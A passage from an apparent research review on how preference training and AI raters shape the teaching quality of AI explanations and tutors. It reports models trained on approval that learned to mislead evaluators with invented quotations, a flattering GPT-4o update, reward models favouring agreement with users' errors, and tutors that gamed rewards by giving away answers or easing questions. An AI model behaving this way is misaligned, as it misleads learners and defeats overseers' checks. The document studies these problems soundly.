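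The students agreed least about mapping, both with one another and with the judge. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore have the least reliable data on mapping, which probably matters most for transfer.

The judge's prompt also contained ten analogies with scores. The first compares an electric circuit to water flowing through pipes and has the top score for all three qualities. According to the prompt, a learner can use it to make correct predictions about circuits. Gentner and Gentner's experiment with water models makes this doubtful for readers who misunderstand how water flows. The prompt presented this analogy as one that teaches well, which only a test of learners could establish.

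Barakat and Kochmar did not run such a test, so neither the judge's scores nor the students' can show which analogies help people learn. Some of the 45 weren't analogies; perfume spreading through a room, for instance, is an example of gas diffusion.

### Where people and AI raters differ

AI raters seem to agree with people more about which explanation is better than about how good each one is. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of why a system had recommended a film. The ratings covered, among other things, whether an explanation was satisfying, helped the reader understand the recommendation and made the reader want to watch the film.

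The models' rankings of the explanations correlated moderately with people's, but their scores agreed poorly with people's scores. Agreement also varied with the model's size and which quality it was rating. For preference training, the ranking matters more than the exact scores.

Neither people nor models reliably noticed false content. This matters because GPT-OSS, the language model that wrote the explanations, sometimes had no information about the viewer or about how the system had chosen the film, and could only guess at the reasons. Most viewers can't check such a guess, just as the trainee teachers who watched the faulty video about force couldn't check the physics. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend a separate check for factual accuracy, which would also be sensible for explanations of science.

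### Scores and learning in one trial

Ai and colleagues gave learners explanations that AI judges had scored highly. The lesson taught a strategy for finding the one broken gate in a circuit of batteries, bulbs and numbered gates. A learner can supply power at a chosen point and see whether the bulb lights. If it does, the broken gate is before that point, and if it stays dark, the broken gate is after it.

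The best first test rules out half the possible faults whatever the result. The researchers scored each choice by how much information the test could be expected to provide:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of possible faults in the smaller of the two groups the test would separate. With eight gates, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, and one that splits them one and seven scores 0.54. A test that can't rule anything out scores 0. Some circuits had no perfect test, so the researchers rescaled the scores to give the best available test a 1.

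A program first learned the strategy from example circuits, and language models then turned its rules into explanations in plain English. Three AI judges (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) scored the explanations. The researchers read the top quarter and chose one for each of the three steps in the lesson. They didn't always follow the scores, because some highly rated explanations were wrong. One that described a faulty method for choosing a test received 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 from the judges.

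The AI explanations were much longer than the experts'. For the last step, the experts used fewer than 40 words to tell learners to compare the two groups each test would create and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The AI text gives the same rule in more than 300 words, with headings, numbered steps and invented names such as "Circuit Divider" and "Optimal Test Finder". The language models were instructed to avoid jargon, analogies and metaphors, so the trial tested long, structured explanations in simple words.

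The trial included 144 people recruited online. Of these, 62 received the AI explanations, 42 the expert ones and 40 no explanation. Everyone got feedback on their practice answers. They then solved 15 problems, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works for all three.

| Type of problem | Planned comparison of the three groups |
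|---|---|
| Circuits | No reliable difference (p = 0.32) |
| Water pipes | No reliable difference (p = 0.85) |
| Ordered list | No reliable difference (p = 0.41) |

The researchers had registered this comparison in advance. It gives no sign that either the AI texts or the expert texts helped people overall. That doesn't prove the explanations were useless, because with groups of this size, a gain of a third of a standard deviation would more likely be missed than detected.

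The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on the first problem. On circuits, those with expert texts scored 0.97 standard deviations higher than those with AI texts and 1.08 higher than those with no explanation. Those with AI texts did no better than those with no explanation. The advantage for expert texts is large, but one reason for caution is that the first problem came after the lesson. The explanations may therefore have affected who did best on it, although the three groups had similar shares of these people.

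The pattern was also harder to find on the other problems. For the ordered list, the expert texts had a reliable advantage only among strong starters who had spent longer reading. For the water pipes, they beat the AI texts only on difficult problems and among strong starters who had read quickly. Researchers who test many subgroups will find some differences by chance, and it's hard to see why slow reading should matter for one task and fast reading for another. The expert texts also brought no comparable benefit to the 88 weaker starters, who presumably needed an explanation more.

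The judges had rated the AI explanations higher than the hand-made templates from earlier studies and texts from a language model without the rest of the system. But the paper reports no score for the expert texts, which the judges saw only as reference answers to compare the AI texts with. There is therefore no evidence that the judges preferred the AI explanations to the expert texts, which were better at teaching learners who started out strong.

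The templates' low scores are weak evidence of whether AI judges reward approachability over teaching. The judges found that the templates lacked accessibility and educational value. One template reads, "This is a wrong move. Contrast: No triplet." In the earlier study, learners saw such text alongside pictures of a board game. The judges probably saw only the words, in which case many people would have agreed with them.

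The trial therefore supports only the weakest of the three claims about ratings, and only loosely: that they do not reflect differences in learning. High scores from AI judges did not guarantee a measurable benefit to learners. Ai and colleagues suggest that the long texts demanded more effort than the task was worth and that the judges' criteria did not penalise this. This is plausible, but the judges were models from early 2025, and the newer judges that mark down padding might have scored the long texts differently.

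Researchers could easily make the missing comparison by removing the model answers from the prompt and asking the same judges to score the expert and AI texts side by side. If the judges preferred the 300-word version of the halving rule, researchers could repeat the trial with more people, identifying strong starters before the lesson, to find out whether the judges had preferred the worse explanation.

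## What preference training does with a small bias in ratings

The argument's fourth premise is that training pushes language models hard towards whatever raters favour. In theory, training can spread a feature that wins only 55% of comparisons from one answer in five to nearly two in three. Experiments confirm that training magnifies shared preferences, though not always by as much as the theory allows. Whether readers then learn less depends on how well the favoured explanations teach, which we can't tell from the ratings alone.

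### From votes to rewards

Suppose a language model can write a plain version and an approachable version of every explanation, and the two differ in no other way that matters to raters. Raters shown both have a weak preference for the approachable version, choosing it 55% of the time.

Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the formula from the previous section, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of winning is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Call the approachable version's chance of winning P and its advantage in reward δ. Solving the formula for δ gives the logarithm of the odds:

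δ = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The formula treats each choice as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that this assumption fails when raters share a preference for something else, such as longer answers. Collecting more ratings averages out random errors but not a bias the raters share.

### From rewards to answers

Training looks for a language model whose answers get high rewards. Developers usually limit the search by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. For each question, the software tries to maximise:

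average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is the chance that the original model would write a particular answer, and the new probability is the chance that the trained model would. The second average is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as the two models diverge. β sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence, so a smaller β allows the model to move further from the original to increase the reward.

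At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer to a question. If it were higher for one answer, giving that answer more probability would improve the total. Rearranging gives the standard solution:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

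Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two versions of one explanation, Z is the same and the rewards differ only by δ. Dividing one version's formula by the other's leaves:

new odds of the approachable version = old odds × e^(δ / β)

A small preference can therefore have a large effect when β is small. *Users as Annotators* (2025), for example, used a β of 0.1 for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution. With that β and a δ of 0.20, the odds of the approachable version are multiplied by about 7.4. If the original model wrote that version 20% of the time, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the trained model writes it about 65% of the time.

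| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of approachable versions, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

These values of β assume that rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce language models that write quite differently.

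### What readers gain or lose

Suppose people who read the approachable version score 5 points lower on a 100-point test. Training has switched 45% of the answers from plain to approachable, so the average score falls by 5 × 0.45, or about 2.3 points. The 5-point drop is hypothetical, and some approachable features have raised scores in experiments.

The calculation so far assumes that raters can't tell which version teaches better. If they partly notice, the plain version might gain 0.08 in reward, which would shrink the approachable version's advantage to 0.12. The approachable version would then win 53% of comparisons, and its share would still rise, to about 45%. The table extends the example to raters who value teaching more highly.

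| Reward for better teaching | Net advantage of approachable version | Share after training | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 65% | −2.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 45% | −1.3 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 8% | +0.6 |

If raters give only a little weight to how much an explanation teaches, training still makes explanations worse, but by less than if they gave it none. Once they give teaching more weight than approachability, the same mechanism makes explanations better.

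If both versions teach equally well, readers lose nothing even when the approachable share reaches 65%. If the approachable version teaches 5 points more, readers gain 2.3 points. Training magnifies a preference whether it helps or hurts readers, so the fourth premise implies harm only if the third also holds, that approachable features add nothing to learning or reduce it.

The votes can't show which of these cases applies. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raters would make exactly the same choices whether a feature made answers better or all raters were biased towards it. Comparing raters can show that one is more biased than another, but not how biased they are as a group. So if raters prefer approachable explanations 55% of the time, those explanations could teach more, less or the same, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't settle the question.

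### Answers that differ in many ways

In practice, an approachable answer may also be longer, vaguer or better organised than a plain one, and the reward model gives a single score to the whole answer. If a model's approachable answers tend to be vague and raters dislike vagueness, training could make the model less approachable even though raters like approachability.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training would, in the ideal case, make a behaviour more common. Light training does this if answers that show the behaviour have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Answers with the behaviour can win most comparisons and still not meet this condition, because a few very badly received ones can pull the average down. Under strong training, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a model could drop its tasteless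 jokes, keep its charming ones and joke more overall, even if jokes had a low average reward to begin with.

The size of the change also depends on how often the model used analogies before training. If it almost never wrote them, training has few examples to reward, while a model that used them half the time can shift much more in either direction.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on answers that agree with users' mistakes. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

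They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, agreement became more common on questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This experiment selected among finished answers instead of training the model, but it shows that favouring higher-reward answers can either increase or reduce agreement. A model's answer to a pupil who thinks the first bulb uses up current may therefore depend on whether the reward model favours agreement on that question.

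### How far training goes in practice

The formula describes a perfect optimiser with unlimited data. Developers stop training much earlier, and a language model may never find the ideal solution. The formula's predictions can therefore be too high, and experiments with known preferences give some idea of how much too high.

Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias in simulated ratings. They ended each answer in an existing collection with a first name that suggested a gender and an ethnic group, then had 60 simulated raters choose between answers. The raters' average bias towards certain names was worth about 1.0 in reward, enough to win 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. DPO raised the language model's probability of using the favoured kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96.

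The odds thus rose 24-fold, which is the increase the formula gives for a β of about 0.3. Training at that value changes the model much less than at the 0.1 in the worked example. If training amplified approachability as it did the names, a 55% preference would raise its share from 20% to about 32%, and the average score would fall by 0.6 points instead of 2.3. This estimate is rough, because a name at the end of an answer is easy for a model to learn, while approachability runs through the whole text and raters may not agree on what it is.

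*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) found a much larger change in word choice alongside a much weaker preference. The study had two versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The version that Meta had given further training, including DPO, used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, 29 times the other version's rate of 4.3.

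Juzek and Ward then created 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were similar in length and covered the same content, but one contained more of the words that the trained model overused. Most participants were from Africa, because AI companies often recruit annotators in the Global South. Across 4,039 choices, participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. A preference this small would be hard to detect without thousands of ratings.

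By the formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10. At a β of 0.1, that would raise the odds only 2.6-fold, so it doesn't readily explain a 29-fold increase. The training may have been stronger or have come in several rounds. Other differences between the two Llama versions could also have contributed, and "underscore" is one of the words whose use had grown most. The participants also weren't the people whose choices Meta used. The study makes it plausible that preference training spreads a style, but it didn't test this by training a model on the participants' choices.

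Raters' preference for the familiar may also make a model's answers more alike. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research that traced part of the loss of variety in trained models to people's preference for familiar text. Models could then come to rely on the water-pipe analogy and rarely use the moving crowd or the train on a circular track. This would most hurt readers who misunderstand pipes, even if the water analogy were the best single choice for the average reader.

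### Correcting a bias without moving it

A developer who knows about a bias can correct for it, most simply by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer has the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues derived mathematically the smallest penalty that would keep a behaviour as common as it was in the original model, but they did not train a model with it. In the worked example, this penalty is 0.20, which cancels the approachable version's advantage and leaves its share at 20%.

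Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate the raters' bias during training. Their method adds a number for how much each rater likes a specified feature, so that this number, rather than the language model, accounts for the bias. It removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names. They also tried it on 30,847 choices by real annotators, many of whom preferred longer answers. It removed about half the extra length that ordinary DPO produced, with no loss in judged quality.

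Both methods require someone to decide how common the feature should be. By default, they keep it as common as it was before training. That is sensible for names, which have nothing to do with quality, but it would be a mistake for an analogy that helps readers solve new problems, because the correction would remove part of its benefit.

Correcting for one bias can also shift the training pressure to another feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for every additional word or part of a word in an answer. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty they tried.

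| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | No change | No change |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Both stayed at their original levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to be brief drops its hedges, and that reward models tend to reward the confident text that remains. A simpler possibility is that shorter answers left less room for reasoning. The experiment used one small model, with four training runs per setting.

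The same thing could happen with approachability, though nobody seems to have tested it. If a developer penalised phrases such as "You've got this!", training might favour breezy metaphors or a more confident tone instead, provided the reward model also scored those highly.

Ordinary tests of reward models can't rule out such a shift because they score a fixed collection of answers, while training leads the language model to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed collection can look identical whether a correction worked, moved the problem elsewhere or went too far, even if the testers know the real quality of every answer. Developers therefore need to examine what the trained model writes and measure several features besides the one they corrected.

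Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to show that it succeeded by this standard. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the studies found better answers after training or selection, but didn't check a stated list of other features for unwanted changes.

Some newer methods correct several biases at once. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the last step of a reward model, which converts the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The method first identifies which patterns in that representation correspond to length, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and similar features. For each new set of answers, it then reduces the influence of the features that affect the scores most.

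Across five reward models, this correction raised accuracy on three tests by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on a test in which style and people's preferences conflict. Average accuracy there rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

The benefits partly carried over to training. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models using one of the reward models, both before and after it was corrected, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers.

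| Language model | Reward model used | Quality, out of 10 | Verbosity score | Flattery score | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
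| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made both language models wordier and more flattering. The correction removed most or all of that effect, and quality stayed about the same or improved. Encouragingly, verbosity and flattery fell together instead of one replacing the other. However, the results don't cover confidence, which rose in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, and an AI judge supplied the scores. Liu and colleagues also didn't correct for warmth, analogies or human-like metaphors. To correct for these, a developer would have to teach the software to recognise them and then decide how much of each is too much.

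### What happens when models train on approval

The best-known experiment on training for approval used small models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed after the models were trained.

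| Task | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate, but the models got better at defending wrong ones, for example by inventing quotations or by arguing consistently where they would previously have contradicted themselves. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the story questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

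ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports a re-run of part of the work and gives reasons to doubt that ordinary training would do this. The original software cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed for about 87% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. With the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-run covered only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

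Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that the missing stories were realistic, since people with little time can't check long articles either. For story questions, the critics have the better case, because a developer can easily show the story to a reward model. For explanations, the flawed version, in which the reward model lacked information it needed, may be closer to real training. A rater sees the explanation but not how the reader later does on a test, and adding text to the prompt can't supply that result. The re-run also gives reason for optimism, because training improved accuracy once the reward model had the information to judge it.

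The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an example from a real product. OpenAI says its training combines several rewards, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and that the weight of each shapes the model's behaviour. It thinks an added reward based on users' clicks helped to upset that balance. This resembles the worked example, where the share of approachable explanations rises once raters' liking for approachability outweighs the reward for good teaching.

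Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests and user trials looked good, and no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It now intends to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

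OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change might catch flattery that people tire of after a few weeks. It seems less likely to catch explanations that teach too little, because satisfied readers may never take a test that shows what they didn't learn.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

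OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problems. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

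The goblin episode shows that a reward for a friendly teaching style can spread one kind of metaphor well beyond where developers wanted it. However, the goblins came from a reward that OpenAI designed, not from users' ratings, and a goblin in a metaphor may do a reader no harm. The episode also weakens the objection that developers will correct such biases. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data only months after the first complaints, and unhelpful analogies are far harder to count than goblins.

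None of this research measured learning. Wen and colleagues tested whether people could spot wrong answers, and OpenAI tracked how its models behaved. No published study seems to have compared how much people learn from the same model before and after preference training.

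## Training and testing on measured learning

Developers could train and test AI tutors on signals that measure learning more directly than clarity ratings do. Researchers have tried at least four: scores against a list of good teaching practices (a *rubric*), simulated students' answers, real students' next answers, and delayed tests. A tutor can do well on any of them without teaching much, and the most direct measures of learning take the longest to collect.

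| Signal | What it observes | How a tutor can score well without teaching | Wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | Whether the text looks like good teaching | Displaying the listed practices, such as questions and praise | Minutes, or seconds with an AI judge |
| Simulated student | Whether another language model solves more problems | Giving the answer away | Minutes |
| Real student's next answer | Whether a student solves the next problem alone | Making the next question easier | Minutes per student, but with many students |
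| Delayed test | What a student can still do later | Coaching students on the test questions | A week to a year |

### Scoring the teaching

Raters using a rubric look for specific practices instead of giving an overall impression. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-item rubric for a maths tutor's replies. A good reply is accurate, moves the student forward, identifies the error, gives a useful hint, holds back the final answer and encourages the student. Encouragement earns credit even if it doesn't help the student learn, so a rubric can include the same preference for warmth that critics suspect in ratings.

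Raters may also disagree with each other. Two university students used this rubric to score replies at 50 points in maths dialogues, and their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The correlation was even lower, at 0.06, when they ranked the replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. Experienced teachers might agree more.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that experienced tutors in Google's British trial of LearnLM edited or rewrote 25.6% of the AI's drafts. Of those changes, 44.3% adjusted the pace, for example by ending a series of questions before the pupil lost patience. Another 19.5% adjusted the tone, often by adding a personal touch. The tutors evidently thought that some pupils needed more warmth and fewer questions. The trial didn't compare edited messages with unedited ones, so it can't show whether the tutors were right.

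An AI judge can apply a rubric far more cheaply, and *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor on such a judge's scores for whole conversations. But models can adapt to a rubric quickly. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) had an AI judge score tutors' conversations with a simulated student. Claude Opus 4.8's score for rigour rose from 0.48 to 0.92 out of 1 when its instructions included the rubric. The model may have taught better, but it could have achieved the same rise just by learning what the judge scores highly.

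### Simulated students

Software can test a simulated student thousands of times without tiring it. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used one to train a small tutor by *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-reward responses more likely, as preference training does. A second language model, the student, attempted a maths problem, talked to the tutor and then tried the same problem again with the conversation still in view. The reward was:

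share of correct final attempts − λ if an AI judge rejected the tutoring

The judges rejected conversations that gave away the solution or were otherwise unhelpful, and λ set the size of the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor mostly learned to tell the student the answer. Giving away answers also makes it hard to compare tutors by the student's success. GPT-4o raised the success rate by 33.1 points and gave away the solution in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 4.3 points and 0.9% for LearnLM 2.0. A separate reward model for good teaching scored LearnLM much higher. A developer would therefore choose GPT-4o based on the success rate and LearnLM based on the reward model, but neither measure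 shows which tutor would teach a person more.

Macina and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of giving away answers. They tested the student on a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and hid everything the tutor had said. The student could still see its own side of the conversation. They measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

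A student that improves from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25. (If the student got worse, they used the plain difference.)

Giving away the answer no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so the tutor kept doing it. It gave the solution in 61% of conversations, and the simulated student gained 0.23. When the researchers penalised conversations that contained a solution or a false statement, the share fell to 31% and the gain was 0.25. The simulated student apparently benefited as much from copying a solution as from working it out. People may not, since the Turkish students who copied from a chatbot did worse on their exam. The comparison uses only one training run for each setting.

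The full method also changed how the largest tutor taught. Requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The tutor stopped setting independent work, whose benefits come only after the single problem that counted towards the reward. Encouragement stayed at about 2%, because it neither raised nor lowered the reward. A simulated student doesn't get discouraged, so this kind of training can't show whether warmth would help a person who was about to give up.

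A more realistic student simulator might help. *StudentSim* (2026) trained one on the behaviour of real chess learners and used it to train a tutor. Competitive players rated this tutor's advice higher than advice from a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 was also less accurate than one with no reinforcement learning. But the researchers judged success by ratings, so the study doesn't show that anyone's chess improved.

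### What students do next

A student's next answer gives evidence of learning within minutes. Scarlatos and colleagues scored each possible tutor reply half on the rubric and half on a model's estimate of the chance that the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly. They then used these scores for preference training. The predicted chance of a correct answer averaged 65% after the trained tutor's replies, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's.

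Much of the improvement came from asking easier questions. In one dialogue, a student has miscalculated the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen. GPT-4o asks for the total profit again, and the student's predicted chance of success is 59%. The trained tutor asks for 50 divided by 2, which raises the predicted chance to 84%. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but no real students took part, and the score would also favour a tutor that never let a student attempt anything hard.

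Khan Academy, which provides free online lessons, tests its AI tutor, Khanmigo, by recording whether a student who has chatted with it solves the next problem on the same skill without help. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* that more than 40 live experiments in five months together raised correct next answers by 10%. Some of that gain may be luck, because anyone who runs many tests and keeps the winners will also keep a few changes that did nothing.

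Each gain was small and took a lot of data to find. Khan Academy reports that showing the tutor a student's recent results raised correct next answers by 3.4% in a test with 608,000 conversations. Udeshi and colleagues give a margin of error of 3.79% for this change, so even with that much data, zero effect was just within the margin of error. When the tutor got better at withholding answers, some students found new ways to coax them out, and part of the improvement disappeared.

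These experiments didn't ask students how much they liked the tutor. The nearest measure is conversation length, which didn't always increase when learning did. When Khan Academy upgraded the model that checks the maths, correct next answers rose by 3.41%, with a margin of error of the same size, but conversations got 3.54% shorter.

The choice of which answer to count as the next one also matters. In the LearnLM trial, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 got help after a wrong answer, then tried the same question again and later moved on to a new topic.

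| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Chat with a human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Chat with LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students helped by human tutors did 26 points better than students given hints when they retried the same question, but less than 5 points better on the next topic. A developer who rewarded success on the retry would greatly overestimate the benefit of tutoring. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

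In this trial, the support that pupils rated higher also taught them more. Pupils who chatted with a tutor rated the support 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.6 for hints. But only 27 pupils answered the survey, and the published ratings don't separate LearnLM from the human tutors. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that the platform also presented the tutor to pupils as human, so the ratings don't show how pupils would have judged a tutor they knew was an AI.

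None of these projects used real students' answers directly as the reward for training a model to explain. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, came closest, but their algorithm chose practice problems instead of writing explanations. It used each student's attempts, code edits and chats to estimate what they knew, then set the difficulty of the next problem. In a five-month Python course in Taipei, 770 students had the same lessons and chatbot but were randomly assigned to either this adaptive sequence of problems or a fixed one. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Beginners gained more (0.215), while students with experience gained almost nothing.

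The researchers describe the original online course as high quality partly because learners had rated it 4.9 out of 5. That rating could have risen by at most 0.1, so it could not have shown much of the improvement.

### Tests a week or more later

A correct answer during practice doesn't guarantee that a student will remember the method. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, studied more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee who used maths software for one 50-minute session. Some pupils had an AI tutor, and some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A week later, all the pupils took a short test on material they had practised and material they hadn't.

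The AI tutor made pupils more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On the delayed test a week later, its clearest benefit was about 3 percentage points on one practised question, among pupils who had to get three correct answers in a row during practice. That gain was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no gain on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised. The three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who reached that target in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but didn't by itself produce a clear gain on the delayed test. A developer who trained on success during practice would therefore have overestimated how much pupils learned.

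Delayed tests can be misleading too, if a tutor prepares students for the specific questions. Google and the education group Fab AI guarded against this in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) by having an outside company write the tests, half of which covered material from beyond the trial period. The study enrolled 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, some classes used Gemini's Guided Learning, a feature that mostly asks questions, in half their maths lessons, while others had ordinary lessons. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more, with a margin of error from 0.027 to 0.488. Pupils who started out stronger benefited more.

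Teachers said that pupils rushed to the Gemini lessons and asked for more time, so enthusiasm and learning seem to have risen together. But the trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons, not with a different style of explanation. Pupils also shared tablets, so the researchers couldn't link conversations to individual test scores. Even with separate tablets, it would be hard to tell from one score after 12 hours of lessons which explanation had helped.

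The problem is worse over a whole year. Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils in 18 Tennessee schools for two years and found that practice with Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Earlier research had found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. An approachable tone could help indirectly if it persuaded more pupils to ask for help, but a test of a single explanation wouldn't measure that benefit.

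### An experiment on approachable features

To test whether raters overvalue approachability, researchers could take one correct explanation and write eight versions, one for each combination of including or omitting warmth, an analogy and an anthropomorphic metaphor. If the explanation were about electric circuits, the version with all three would have a warm tone, compare the circuit to water pipes and describe electrons as wanting to move. Using several topics, with more than one analogy for each, would keep the result from depending on the quality of a single analogy.

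All eight versions should have the same length and contain the same physics. Writers could lengthen the shorter ones by restating a rule in plain words, but not by adding a worked example, which might teach something new. This control is imperfect because restatement may bore readers and lower the plain version's ratings.

Separate groups of learners, paid annotators, physics teachers and AI judges would choose between versions of an explanation that differ in one feature. Other learners would take a pretest, read one version chosen at random and predict their score. They would then take one test immediately and another a week later. The delayed test would include transfer questions, such as the one about the second bulb, and questions that reveal misconceptions, such as whether the bulb nearer the battery lights first. The people who write the tests shouldn't see the explanations, so that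 the choice and wording of questions can't favour one version.

Each feature is present for half of the learners, so every learner counts towards all three comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers need:

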